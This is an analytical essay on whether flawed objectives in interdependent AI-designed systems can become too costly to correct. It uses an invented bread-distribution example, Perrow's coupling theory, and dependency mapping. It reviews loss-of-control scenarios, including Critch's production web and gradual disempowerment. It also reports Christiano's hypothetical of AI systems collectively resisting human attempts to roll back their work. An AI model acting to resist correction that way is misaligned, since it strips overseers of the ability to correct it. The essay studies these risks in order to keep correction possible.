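# Tight coupling and interdependence: when flawed objectives in AI-designed systems become too costly to correct

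## The question, its terms and the argument for irreversibility

A system is tightly coupled when there is so little slack between its parts that a change in one soon forces a change in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow used the idea to explain accidents in complex technologies, but it also applies to repairs. When many pieces of software take their inputs from one another, an engineer who changes one of them changes the conditions under which the others run, even if the change is an improvement.

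The rules of an AI-designed system come from training or automated tuning, whereas people write the rules of a conventional program. Training pushes the system towards whatever its designers measured, which may differ from what they wanted. Normally, someone notices the problem and the system is retuned. But writers since the 1970s have worried that this may stop being possible. Once enough systems depend on each other, people might find a flawed objective, agree that it is flawed, and still leave it in place because removing it would bring down services that everyone needs. The question is whether such a point exists, and whether anyone could tell in advance how close a given set of systems is to it.

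### Six systems and a shortage of bread

The embedded objective of a set of linked systems is the goal that the set in fact pursues, whether or not anyone still chooses it. An invented example makes the definition easier to use. Suppose a food distributor supplies shops across a region through six AI-designed systems:

- F, the demand forecast, predicts how much of each product each district will buy next week. It learns from recorded sales.
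- P, pricing, sets shelf prices from F's predictions.
- O, ordering, turns F's predictions and P's prices into orders to suppliers.
- C, supplier credit, sets how much money the distributor advances to each supplier, going by the size of O's orders.
- T, the tax estimate, computes from prices and orders how much the company should set aside for tax.
- A, audit, compares the figures of the other five with their past values and holds up transactions that look unusual.

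Engineers tuned F to minimise unsold stock. Its scoring penalises forecasts that run high and leave bread on the shelf, but not forecasts that run low and leave the shelf empty. In poor districts, where purchases swing most from week to week, forecasting low was the easiest way to avoid leftovers, and F's forecasts settled a fifth below real demand. Where people would buy 1,000 loaves, F predicts 800. O orders 800, the shops sell 800, and the sales record matches the forecast because it leaves out the customers who found no bread.

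The six systems undersupply poor districts, though nobody at the company decided that they should. F is now only part of the reason. C advances the bakeries enough money to bake 800 loaves, and A treats 800 as normal. The objective is something like "keep waste near zero and let poor districts go short", and it is embedded in the credit limits and the audit thresholds as well as the forecast.

Correction means changing an embedded objective by altering, replacing or removing the systems that carry it. To alter F, engineers would retune it, say by making an empty shelf count as heavily as a leftover loaf. The other systems would still receive a forecast in the same format at the same hour, and only the number would change. To replace F, engineers would install a different forecaster, whose errors the other five systems have not encountered. If they removed F, there would be no forecast, and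 O would need some other basis for its orders, such as a clerk's judgement or last week's sales.

Much of the literature conflates these. The distributor might be unable to run for even a day without a forecast, yet able to change the forecast within days. Conversely, if "order what sold last week" works nearly as well as F, switching F off is easier than finding out what is wrong with it.

### What "irreversible" can mean

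Nobody can undo some of the effects, however much they spend. The distributor will never learn how many people went without bread in the years before anyone noticed the problem, because no till recorded them. When an effect can be undone, the important facts are how much that costs, who has to pay, and how long they have to pay. A correction that would bankrupt the distributor may be affordable for a government, and one that would empty the shops if engineers made it over a weekend may be bearable over two years.

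The correction threshold is the point, if there is one, past which people can correct an objective only by accepting a collapse of the services that depend on it. Someone at the distributor could switch off all six systems tonight, but the region might then run short of food next week. So "irreversible", in this argument, nearly always means "reversible only with consequences that no one would or could accept", and anyone who uses the word should explain what those consequences are.

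Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) set a similar standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an analysis of how AI could contribute to a permanent catastrophe. They write that an assessor who finds that a society has not recovered by some date should report exactly that. A claim of irreversible loss must also explain why the realistic routes to recovery would stay closed. The same standard applies to a flawed forecast. A company's failure to fix it for five years is evidence about the company's priorities as much as about the difficulty of the fix.

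### The argument in four premises

The argument that a correction threshold exists has four premises.

1. Dependence: the systems come to depend on one another.
2. Disturbance: a correction disturbs the dependent systems as a fault would.
3. Cost: the cost of correcting outgrows the means of whoever would have to pay.
4. No staged path: there is no way to split the correction into steps that are each affordable, with the services running in between.

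If all four hold for an objective, correcting it means accepting collapse. If any fails, that conclusion doesn't follow, although the correction may still be slow and unpleasant.

Disturbance is the least obvious of these, but the bread example illustrates it. Suppose engineers repair F overnight, and its forecast rises from 800 loaves to 1,000. O orders a quarter more. C's advances still cover only 800 loaves, so the bakeries can't buy the extra flour in time. A holds up the orders because its designers built it to stop jumps like this in a single week. C and A would have responded in the same way to a bug that inflated every forecast by a quarter, because the forecast alone doesn't show whether a change is a correction or a fault.

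The example also shows that the argument needs the premise about staging. If the engineers instead raised F's forecast by 2 per cent a week, no single step would be large enough for A to hold it up, C's advances would grow along with the orders, and the forecast would pass 1,000 within twelve weeks. The first two premises would still be true, but the objective could be corrected. Dependence alone doesn't rule out this kind of correction. Someone would also have to show that the steps can't be small, that they interfere with each other, or that the flaw is too harmful to leave running for twelve weeks.

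### Where the argument comes from

The oldest and most compact version of the argument comes from Joseph Weizenbaum, the computer scientist who wrote the early chatbot ELIZA. He argued in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) that a computer thoroughly integrated into a structure "can no longer be factored out without fatally impairing the whole structure", a passage the writer Nicholas Carr quotes on Edge, an online magazine of ideas. Weizenbaum called this claim "virtually a tautology" but thought it a useful reminder that bringing computers into some complex activities may be an irreversible commitment. In a sentence Carr quotes in *Eliza's world*, a post on his blog Rough Type, Weizenbaum also insisted that modern society had not needed the computer to survive and that people had created the dependence.

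The technology writer Kevin Kelly tested the passage on his site The Technium by replacing Weizenbaum's "computer" with "printing", and it still read sensibly. The substitution somewhat weakens the argument. Weizenbaum assumes dependence ("once it is so thoroughly integrated") rather than arguing for it, and his conclusion follows from what those words mean. His claim also concerns only removal. Printing couldn't be removed from the modern world either, yet for centuries publishers have corrected errors, changed presses and dropped whole genres without any collapse. A structure that can't do without a technology may still be able to change what the technology does.

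David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that avoiding a technology's harms requires people to know about them while they can still change the technology, and that this rarely happens. In a passage that appears in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018), he says that nobody can foresee what a young technology will do to society, and that by the time the harm shows, people have often built so much of their economy and daily life around the technology that they can hardly control it. He called this the dilemma of control. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the *UCLA Law Review*, adds a reason for the timing: a technology's effects become evident only as people deploy it, scale it up and embed it in social and economic processes, and these same steps make it hard to change.

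F fits the pattern well. On the day the distributor installed it, one engineer could have changed its scoring in an afternoon, but nobody had any reason to. Collingridge argues that technologies grow to rely on each other, a state he called entrenchment, and that they become harder to change. He allows that control is sometimes impossible, but his general claim is only that it becomes difficult. He also advised choosing technologies that stay easy to correct. That advice makes sense only if a staged path can be kept open, so his work gives little support to the premise that none exists.

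Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, addresses AI specifically in *What failure looks like* (2019). He describes a slow failure in two parts, rejecting the stock picture of a malicious machine that takes its makers by surprise. In the first part, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure, and what they can't measure falls behind. F is a small case of this, since unsold loaves are easy to count and unmet hunger isn't. In the second part, systems that tend to expand their own influence spread through an automated economy until society could not recover from a correlated automation failure, in which many automated systems fail at the same time.

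Correlation matters because systems usually survive a failure by relying on whatever still works. If one forecaster fails, another can cover for it, unless they all run on the same underlying model and that model is what failed. Christiano is describing failures, though, while the premise about disturbance concerns corrections. His reasoning extends to a correction that affects every system at once, such as the sudden withdrawal of a model that all six of the distributor's systems run on. It doesn't extend to a correction that engineers deliberately spread out, because spreading it out helps keep the disturbances uncorrelated.

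In a later interview, on the podcast AXRP (2021), Christiano gave a second reason for irreversibility, which is that AI systems could resist correction. He imagined people delegating all their work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other options, he said, and the collective system could also stop anyone who tried to take the work back, because almost all of the "people" doing anything in the world, most of them AIs, would not want it. Eventually, he told the host, Daniel Filan, "you're not going to be able to roll back those changes". Having no other options is a matter of dependence and cost, whereas resistance requires systems that can recognise an attempted correction and oppose it. Such resistance would work even if the systems were only loosely coupled. No system in the food chain resists correction, and A holds up the corrected orders because they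 are large.

In the comment thread under the 2019 post, another researcher, Carl Shulman, questioned whether the middle stage of Christiano's story could last. He argued that if people have fairly well-aligned AI, they will immediately use it to build better-aligned AI and to reverse most of the damage from things like click-maximising feeds. If they have lost the power to reverse such things, they will go on to lose control almost completely. Either way, the half-flawed, half-working world is unstable. Christiano wrote in the same thread that his median outcome is that people solve alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman's argument is strong for flaws that everyone can see, but the bread shortage lasts because no one is measuring it, and better tools for fixing F don't help until somebody looks for the problem.

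In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Andrew Critch (2021) explains why the dependence would grow even if nobody wanted it, which the earlier versions do not. He describes processes that tend to play out whichever agents carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one walker is distracted, the rest keep going, and the straggler hurries to rejoin them. Critch observes that it can be easier to keep one person away from the restaurant by persuading the whole group to go elsewhere than by persuading that person alone.

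The observation also applies to correction. Suppose the distributor's engineers raise F's forecast to 1,000 by hand and change nothing else. A holds up the extra orders, so the shops receive and sell only 800 loaves. F learns from sales, so its forecast drifts back towards 800, in line with the other systems. Changing F, C and A together might take less work. Engineers therefore need to choose the stages of a correction carefully, because small changes to all the systems that carry the flaw can work where a complete change to one of them fails.

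Critch's main story is the "production web". Firms adopt software that automates management, because those that don't adopt it fall behind. The most automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and other sectors trade mostly with one another, until together they can run with no input from outside. Each firm nominally maximises production in its sector, but its true objective is a large network of parameters that nobody can read. By the time people agree that these objectives are bad for them, the firms' facilities are "pervasive, well-defended, and intertwined with our basic needs". In one variant, some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but the governments find no way to do it short of civil war against the firms and the people who depend on them to survive, so no shutdown happens.

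The argument is strong on dependence, since competition is a familiar force and Critch shows it producing dependence in several versions of the story. He also remarks, borrowing Perrow's term, that tight couplings often require further tight couplings to patch the problems they cause. The story assumes the premise about cost. Governments would certainly not accept a civil war, but the story stipulates that they have no less costly option. Critch doesn't claim to have proved this, and he says he thinks the problems in the stories are tractable.

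### Gradual disempowerment and the objection from checks and balances

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of the argument, applied to whole societies. It observes that economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people. Firms need workers, states need taxpayers and soldiers, and ideas need human minds to spread through. If AI does the work, pays the taxes (through the profits it generates) and produces the culture, these systems need people less and have less reason to serve them. This drift can continue without any AI plotting it, even while every individual system follows its specification faithfully. It is the same problem as the embedded objective in the food chain, on the scale of a civilisation.

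Their fifth claim is the dependence premise. They argue at length that societal systems are interdependent and that misalignment in one can aggravate misalignment in the others. They also argue that measures limiting the influence of AI usually give up some economic value, and the more they give up, the stronger the incentive to get around them. A country that holds back alone may end up weaker than countries that don't. So correction becomes more costly partly because others can gain an advantage over whoever attempts it.

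Kulveit and colleagues themselves raise the natural objection that interdependence makes correction possible, because these systems check one another. States regulate markets and culture influences governments, so on this view, if one system goes wrong, the others can correct it.

They give three replies. First, one system's influence on another does not inherently favor human interests, so the channels that let a state discipline an industry also let an industry capture a state. Their example is the tobacco companies, which spent decades shaping both policy and attitudes. Second, fixing one system can shift the burden to another. If the state redistributes AI-generated wealth to people who have lost their wages, it repairs the economy but gains economic leverage over citizens who used to fund it and now depend on it. Third, the incentives to replace people with AI act on each system separately,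 so there is no reason to expect one system to keep serving human interests while the others stop doing so.

These replies vary in strength. The point about neutral channels supports either side, and the tobacco case counts against those who cite it. Governments did eventually restrict smoking and tobacco advertising, though the correction was late and expensive. The shifted burden is more troubling, because there the correction itself does the harm. This is about as close as the paper comes to arguing for the disturbance premise, but it shows a burden moving from one place to another, and the total might still be bearable. The reply about common incentives is the strongest, because a check works only if it is less flawed than what it checks. The audit system, A, is supposed to check F, but its baseline for normal behavior comes from years when F was already wrong, so it protects the error.

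They also argue that people would not necessarily notice and coordinate to stop it, because the pressures on each system spill into the others. People might use the state to protect their economic position, while firms that profit from replacing them might use their growing wealth to change government policy and public opinion.

Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge how little anyone knows about the stages of this process. They write that no one has a concrete plausible plan for stopping it, which leaves open whether it can be stopped. They believe that intervention is still possible at present, and they list the thresholds beyond which human influence is "critically compromised" among the questions for future research. Yet their abstract describes a loss of influence that could be "effectively irreversible", and they kept the phrase in the version they published at a machine learning conference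 later that year. They therefore assume that a threshold exists without knowing where it lies.

### Keeping the switch and losing the alternative

Sienicki and Sienicki apply the argument to a single organisation. An organisation may keep its legal authority over an AI-mediated process and its physical access to the machines, yet find it harder and harder to intervene because it has no workable alternative. They write that what matters is whether delegation "remains reversible in practice", and that depends partly on whether people still have the knowledge and organisation to do the work themselves.

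They consider switching off a serious option that works when people can identify the danger in time, trace it to components they can reach, and interrupt those components without creating a greater hazard. The distributor does badly on the first condition because the shortage went unnoticed for years. The flaw is easy to trace to F, but part of it is now in C and A. Whether an interruption would do more harm than the flaw depends on what else could produce next week's orders.

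They also write the capacity to intervene as a function of six factors:

C_int = f(L_loc, O_obs, A_auth, I_iso, D_dep, B_red)

Here L_loc is the ability to locate the process, O_obs is how well people can observe its behaviour, A_auth is the availability of someone with effective authority to act, I_iso is the ability to isolate components, D_dep is the dependence of important functions on the system, and B_red is the availability of independent fallback. According to the paper, the formula supplies neither a calibrated index nor a specific functional form. It serves as a list of things to check. B_red comes with a warning, because extra copies can keep a service running during a shutdown but can also be copies of the thing that needs shutting down.

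Sienicki and Sienicki commit to less than the other writers. They treat dependence as a fact to establish case by case, and note that interconnection alone doesn't establish that a disturbance will spread. They argue that a shutdown can itself do harm, which is a conditional form of the disturbance premise. They also treat high cost only as a possibility, and say that independent fallback systems, retained expertise and tested transition procedures can reduce it. A tested transition procedure is a staged path, so they reject the fourth premise as a general truth.

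Weizenbaum, Christiano and Critch all give reasons to expect that abruptly correcting a deeply embedded objective would be ruinous, but none of them argues that correcting it gradually would be. Weizenbaum's phrase "factored out" treats removal as a single act, Christiano's correlated failure affects everything at once, and the governments in Critch's story consider only a complete shutdown or nothing. Whether gradual correction would be ruinous depends on how much slack lies between the particular systems and how many of them can change in the same week.

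## Judging how tightly systems are coupled

Charles Perrow's *Normal Accidents* (1984) made slack a central idea in the study of accidents. Perrow wanted to know why some technologies have accidents even when nobody has been especially careless. He wasn't writing about correcting flawed objectives, and his theory applies to that problem only in part. But with a little work, his list of signs of tight coupling can be used to estimate how long a correction can take before the systems around it fail.

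### Three Mile Island

Perrow developed the theory after the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. *Book Review*, a summary of his book for a course at Ohio University, describes the accident step by step.

The plant's primary water circuit carried heat from the reactor core to a secondary circuit, where water turned to steam and drove the turbine. The trouble began in the secondary circuit, where perhaps a cup of water leaked from some seals and probably set off a false signal that stopped two pumps. Emergency pumps started, as they should have, but they were pushing against valves that someone had closed for maintenance two days earlier. A repair tag covered one of the two lights that would have shown this, and the operators took eight minutes to find the closed valves.

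Pressure in the primary circuit rose, and a relief valve opened to release some of it, then stuck open. A light on the control panel showed only that the plant had signaled the valve to close, so the operators believed it was shut. Over 140 minutes, 32,000 gallons of coolant escaped through the valve, about a third of what the core held.

All four failures happened within thirteen seconds. The operators then made things worse by following their training. Their instruments suggested that a surge tank was about to fill with water, which would have left the pipes exposed to shocks, so they cut back the pumps that were flooding the core. Perrow writes in *Accidents, Normal*, an encyclopedia entry on his own theory, that three of the four failures had happened before and the fourth was in a newly installed safety device. The operators could easily have handled any one alone. More than half the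 core melted, and all of it might have melted if someone who arrived about two hours into the accident hadn't seen what was wrong.

### The chart and the list of signs

Perrow explained the accident by two properties of the plant. Interactive complexity means that parts affect each other in unplanned ways that operators cannot easily see. It kept the operators from understanding what was happening. Tight coupling kept them from having the time to work it out. He treated the two as separate scales and placed technologies on a chart with four corners:

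| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, aircraft |
| **Loose coupling** | Most manufacturing, the post office | Universities, research firms |

When a dam fails, people understand the failure even if they can't stop it. A university has plenty of unexpected interactions, but a colleague can cover for an absent teacher and a dean can delay or withdraw a bad decision. Perrow expected "normal accidents" in the top right corner of his chart, where small failures can interact in ways nobody anticipated and spread before anyone can stop them. He called them normal because the possibility is built into the system, though they may be rare.

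His signs of tight coupling are these:

- Nobody can delay a step.
- The steps have to happen in a fixed order.
- Only one method reaches the goal.
- Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack.
- Buffers and substitutes exist only where designers deliberately put them.

In a loosely coupled system, by contrast, people can often find a substitute that nobody planned. AHRQ's *Normal Accidents* (2019), a summary from the US agency for healthcare research, defines tight coupling by time alone: once a process has started, people must complete it within a certain period. Many health care organisations are complex, but by that standard only hospitals are tightly coupled.

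In the last chapter of his 1984 book, Perrow weighs each technology's potential for catastrophe against the cost of its alternatives. According to Collins's review, *Charles Perrow's Normal Accidents*, Perrow would ban nuclear weapons and nuclear energy, but for technologies with large enough benefits he would keep trying to reduce accidents and accept that some will happen.

This test assumes that society can give up nuclear power, although a nuclear plant is about as tightly coupled as anything on the chart. Both can be true because the tight links are inside the plant. A city that draws its electricity from several sources can lose one plant and still have power. Perrow writes in his encyclopedia entry that the theory suits single, hard-wired systems, which may be only loosely coupled to one another. Whether people can correct or remove a system therefore depends mainly on its links to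 whatever relies on it. For the food distributor, the coupling between the forecast and the ordering system matters most, far more than the forecast's internals.

Alternatives to a technology also cost more as more systems come to rely on it, so the result of Perrow's test could shift from "abandon it" to "tolerate it" even if the technology is no safer. This resembles the argument for a correction threshold. But his test compares costs, and it gives no reason to think that the cost of an alternative must eventually become unbearable.

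### From accidents to corrections

The premise about disturbance depends on corrections travelling along the same links as faults, and they largely do. If the ordering system, O, can run for three days without a new forecast, it can do so whether the forecasting system, F, crashed or engineers switched it off for repairs.

Engineers, like operators, can miss hidden interactions, and some of their safety improvements have caused accidents. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) use this case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* to show that a safety device can cause an accident.

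A repair can also need things that the emergency has made unavailable. *Organisational accidents and resilience organisations*, a survey of accident theories by the Norwegian research institute SINTEF, describes one such case, the blow-out at the Norwegian oil platform Snorre A. The crew needed drilling mud to hold back the gas, but a ship delivering it might have ignited the gas rising through the sea. They also needed the main power supply to pump the mud, but it was off because it too might have started a fire. The crew did regain control of the well, but a plan that assumed normal supplies and power would have been useless.

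Corrections differ from accidents in three ways. People choose when a correction happens, so they can warn others, prepare fallbacks and wait for a quiet week. They can often undo it if they have kept the old version, whereas a reactor meltdown can't be undone. And Perrow's claim that accidents are inevitable concerns systems that run for a very long time. He notes that after the chemical disaster at Bhopal in India, the US government counted 17 releases in 20 years in the United States with Bhopal's catastrophic potential. None became a catastrophe, because the other conditions, such as the wind or a nearby population, were missing. A correction may happen only once, and although it can go wrong, the theory gives no reason to think that a particular one must. *Perrow's 'System Accidents'*, a comment on the 1984 book, makes the related point that complexity and coupling are states and an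 accident is an event, so the states alone can't produce it.

Perrow supplies the best evidence for the value of warning. Before the year 2000, engineers around the world altered computers that might have failed when the date changed. Some cash machines, power plants and traffic lights failed anyway, but the failures stayed isolated. Perrow credits the repairs and everyone's watching for trouble. He also concedes that the world turned out to be less tightly coupled than "many of us thought". The case is a limited guide to correcting flawed objectives, because the engineers were preserving what the computers already did.

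### Comparing waiting time with replacement time

Perrow's signs mostly come down to two lengths of time. The possibility of delay and the amount of slack determine how long a dependent system can manage without its input. Alternative methods and substitutes determine how long it takes to provide that input in some other way. To judge a link, an assessor can proceed as follows:

1. State the minimum service that the dependent system has to keep up.
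2. Estimate the waiting time, W: how long it can stay above that minimum without new input.
3. Estimate the replacement time, R: how long people need to find, install and validate a substitute.
4. Subtract. If R − W is positive, a fallback has to cover that many days.
5. Check that the fallback can start within W and keep going for the whole gap.

Suppose O can run for 3 days on old forecasts and a validated replacement for F takes 60 days. A fallback then has to cover the remaining 57 days. A team of clerks who could keep up for 21 days would be overwhelmed by the backlog on day 24, 36 days before the replacement was ready. The rule "order what sold last week" needs no clerks and could run for months, so it lasts long enough. Whether its orders are good enough depends on the minimum service required, so that has to be set first.

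With invented but plausible figures, the distributor's six systems look like this:

| System to replace | What runs short first | Can wait (days) | Replacement takes (days) | Fallback must cover (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F, forecast | Ordering | 3 | 60 | 57 |
| O, ordering | Bakeries, which need orders daily | 1 | 45 | 44 |
| A, audit | Orders awaiting clearance | 1 | 40 | 39 |
| P, pricing | Ordering | 14 | 30 | 16 |
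| C, supplier credit | Bakeries, which buy flour on advances | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| T, tax estimate | The monthly tax provision | 30 | 15 | 0 |

T is the only system the company could replace without a fallback. F has the widest gap. Nobody needs A to bake or deliver bread, but its dependents can wait only a day because company rules require clearance for every order. If managers let small orders through unchecked for a month, a change they could make in an afternoon, A's gap would shrink from 39 days to about 10.

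F has also tightened the link that now makes it hard to replace, because it minimizes the unsold stock that would let the shops cope with a few days of bad orders. SINTEF describes the same trade-off in just-in-time production, where companies cut inventory costs but become more vulnerable when one part of the supply chain fails.

Fixed sequences matter when more than one system has to change. If the distributor replaces F first and O later, it deals with the two gaps separately. But suppose a supplier withdraws the AI model behind both systems overnight, and engineers can validate a new O only against the new F's forecasts. Then the new O isn't ready until day 105, so O's fallback must cover 104 days instead of 44.

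All these gaps occur only if the old system stops before the new one is ready. If F can keep running while engineers test its successor, nothing is interrupted, but the flaw lasts 60 more days. A district that is 200 loaves short each week would miss about 1,700 loaves in that time. So the gap matters most when the flaw is too harmful to leave running, or when someone else decides when the old system stops.

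Retuning F leaves no gap, so the main concern is whether the other systems can adjust to the new number as fast as it changes.

The figures need testing. Engineers could estimate W by feeding O old forecasts in one district and watching how quickly its orders go wrong. SINTEF similarly notes that an unplanned shutdown at a process plant, though expensive, gives operators practice and shows whether the emergency valves work. The tests should include bad weeks. Perrow treated coupling as fairly stable, but the organisational psychologist Karl Weick argued from the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife that it tightens under pressure. The airport was crowded, the aircraft were very large for the runway, and visibility was poor. W for O might fall from three days in March to one just before Christmas.

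### Whether anyone can measure coupling

SINTEF lists the objection that Perrow's terms "interactive complexity" and "tight coupling" are so vague that empirical tests are difficult or impossible. Hopkins argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999) that Perrow's theory covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it appears to be wrong in some crucial respects.

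There is good evidence that Perrow's criteria are vague. He lists limited substitutions as a sign of both complexity and tight coupling, so his two scales overlap. Careful readers also disagree about which accidents count as normal accidents. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2023) apply his theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* and say that the Chernobyl disaster unfolded much as Perrow had outlined. But Perrow (2012) had already written in *Getting to Catastrophe* that neither Chernobyl nor Fukushima was a normal accident, because in both cases managers had failed to play safe.

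Frederick Wolf made the most direct attempts to test normal accident theory, using oil refineries. His *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001) notes that few tests had been run since 1984. *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002) studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997, comparing the resources available to each with its record of accidental releases of hazardous substances. Wolf found a statistically significant relationship (p = .01) and concluded that tight coupling may come from managers' budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process.

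The title is stronger than this design can support. The study uses resource availability as a stand-in for coupling, but a well-funded refinery might have fewer releases simply because it replaces worn-out pipes sooner. Many releases are also likely to be failures of a single part, which Perrow's theory isn't meant to explain. The finding about budgets is still relevant to corrections, because if coupling depends partly on spending, an organisation can buy slack before it attempts one.

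Complexity is harder to measure than coupling. Sammarco (2005) sought metrics for it in written software requirements, where changes are easier and cheaper than they are later. Comparing W and R avoids much of this difficulty, because days are easier to count than unexpected interactions. For the same reason, the comparison can't reveal a link that nobody knows exists.

Perrow accepts Hopkins's point about the small category, agreeing that system accidents are rare and that failures of single components are far more common. On measurement, he praises an earlier test by Wolf and Eli Berniker in chemical plants, which he says defines complexity and coupling effectively and supports the theory.

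Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and Karen Marais value Perrow's two terms but say he was wrong to conclude that accidents are inevitable, because the only engineering remedy he considered was redundancy, meaning spare parts and backup systems. Engineers can also simplify a design, decouple its parts or remove the hazard altogether. The criticism is unfair to his later writing, in which he recommends decoupling and points out that there is no engineering reason to keep spent fuel on top of a nuclear plant. But their general point is strong, and it applies to corrections too. A company that finds a gap of 57 days can lengthen W or shorten R instead of treating the gap as fixed.

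### High-reliability organisations

Another group of researchers disagreed with Perrow about what organisations can do. He had argued that tightly coupled systems need central control, because events move fast and only people at the top can see the whole system. He also argued that complex systems need local control, because only the people near a problem can make sense of it. He thought an organisation would find it difficult, perhaps impossible, to have both.

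Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini studied organisations that seemed to manage it, including US aircraft carriers. According to their figures, as reported by SINTEF, more than 10,000 landings typically took place without an accident in a six-month deployment, and aircraft moving around the deck touched each other about once in 7,000 moves. Crew members had overlapping tasks and watched each other's work, and at busy moments authority passed to whoever knew most, whatever their rank. Weick added that a shared culture can substitute for central control, because people who share the same training and stories will act consistently without orders.

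Dulac and colleagues reply that the organisations in these studies weren't tightly coupled. Aircraft carriers in peacetime can delay or divert planes, and air traffic controllers keep planes far enough apart to be able to fix mistakes. Dulac and colleagues also argue that "high reliability" is badly defined. Karlene Roberts's test is whether an organisation could have failed catastrophically tens of thousands of times but didn't, and almost any organisation still operating would pass. Perrow cites the political scientist Scott Sagan, who applied both theories to accidents and near misses in the US nuclear weapons system and found high-reliability theory inadequate.

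Dulac and colleagues seem right about the carriers, and their objection makes the research more useful for corrections, because it suggests that slack was part of what kept those organisations safe. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on a carrier can abort a landing, but the authority is only to stop. A company could copy this practice, with care, by letting any team halt a correction. This works where stopping is safe. At the distributor, stopping the orders empties the shelves, so a team should also be able to return to last week's settings.

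### Applying the theory to AI

Matthijs Maas applied Perrow's theory to AI in a 2018 paper on regulating for "normal AI accidents". Bianchi and colleagues cite him, among others, for the worry that competition to deploy first leads companies to overlook testing. They classed the AI of the time as complex but loosely coupled, because few products fed one model's output into another, and expected future models to become more tightly coupled, like nuclear plants. They also added two properties to Perrow's complexity and coupling. AI is easily available, so failures can start anywhere, and it is incomplete, meaning it works only up to a certain level of accuracy.

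One suggestion for loosening the coupling is to have a person confirm an action, for instance when a language model controls a car. This helps only if the process can wait for the answer. A is such a check, and because orders can't wait, it makes the food chain harder to correct.

Bianchi and colleagues also say that AI is too entangled with future economic development for anyone to stop it, and that abandoning it is not an option. They give no argument for this, and like Weizenbaum's claim, it concerns only removal.

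Since then, attention has turned to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks and often deal with other programs. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) lists "strong coupling" among the risks when many agents interact. The danger it describes is that agents rely on one another even when the others' actions do harm, which is more specific than many agents independently making the same mistake. This differs from Perrow's tight coupling, and it can't be measured by how long a system can wait for an input. C could go ten days without new order figures, yet it would act on a wrong figure the same day. Because a link can be loose for missing inputs but tight for wrong ones, an assessor should also ask what the dependent system does with a wrong number and how soon.

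Shared models affect R, the other side of the comparison. *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) notes that developers reuse a few expensive models across many applications, which is efficient but makes those applications alike. A replacement for F built on the same model may have the same flaw, so R should count only the time needed to find an independent substitute. The paper also argues that cascades are likely to become broader and harder to predict as AI enters critical infrastructure, and that systems operating in closed settings pose less severe risk. Its claims about AI rest on comparisons with other networks, so they are reasons to look for tight links but don't establish that any particular link is tight.

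*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) draws on Perrow to distinguish risks that follow a simple chain of causes from those that arise through feedback and interaction. For the second kind, it recommends studying the whole system's structure and dependencies, since each component may be working as intended. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) adds that many efforts to make AI safe confuse safety with better performance. F shows how much the two can differ, since greater accuracy on recorded sales would only make its forecast of 800 loaves more confident.

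None of this work gives a coupling score for AI in general. Sienicki and Sienicki say that applying Perrow's theory to a particular AI deployment requires an account of the relevant interactions. The distributor's table only begins that account, because it records what runs short first and leaves out slower links, such as O's orders returning to F as recorded sales.

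## Mapping what depends on what

The distributor's waiting times describe one system at a time. A correction that involves several systems also depends on how the links join up, because a change to one system can reach another that has no direct link to it. A dependency graph is a diagram or table of which system needs which other system in order to work. Anyone can draw one for six systems on a sheet of paper, and a computer can follow the same steps for thousands:

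1. List the systems, including any that other companies run.
2. Record what each system needs directly.
3. Follow the links to find what each system needs indirectly.
4. Look for dependency cycles. A cycle is a group of systems each of which depends, directly or through others, on all the rest.
5. Find the fewest links whose removal leaves an order of replacement, in which every system comes after everything it needs.

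### The distributor's map

Suppose the engineers ask the people who run each system what it can't work without, and get these answers:

| System | Needs directly | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| P, pricing | F and C | Prices follow expected demand and the cost of lending to bakeries |
| F, forecast | P | People buy more bread when it is cheaper |
| O, ordering | F | Orders follow the forecast |
| C, supplier credit | O | Advances follow the size of the orders |
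| T, tax estimate | P | Tax depends on prices |
| A, audit | T | A reads the day's figures from a file that T compiles |

The engineers leave two links off the list. O also uses P's prices, but it copies them from a stored list, and T can make do with last month's orders.

Next they trace the indirect links. A change to C can reach P, which needs C. From P it can reach F and T, from F it can reach O, and from T it can reach A. So a change to C can reach every system in the company, as can a change to P, F or O. A change to T can reach only A, and a change to A reaches no other system.

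Propagation cost is the average share of all systems that a change in one system can reach, directly or indirectly. If each system counts as reaching itself, a change to P, F, O or C reaches six systems, a change to T reaches two and a change to A reaches one. That makes 27 of 36 possible pairs, or 75 per cent.

P, F, O and C depend on one another through two loops. P and F need each other, and P also needs C, which needs O, which needs F, which needs P. This makes replacing all four awkward, because engineers test a new system against the systems that feed it. They would want the new P running before they approve the new F, and vice versa, so neither can go first. T and A are outside these loops and can wait until the others are done.

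### Which link to cut

Removing a link means arranging for a system to do without an input, at least for a while. With seven links, the engineers can simply try each one:

| Link removed | Propagation cost | Systems still in a cycle |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | P, F, O, C |
| P's reliance on F | 75% | P, F, O, C |
| P's reliance on C | 50% | P, F |
| F's reliance on P | 58% | None |
| O's reliance on F | 61% | P, F |
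| C's reliance on O | 56% | P, F |
| T's reliance on P | 53% | P, F, O, C |
| A's reliance on T | 61% | P, F, O, C |

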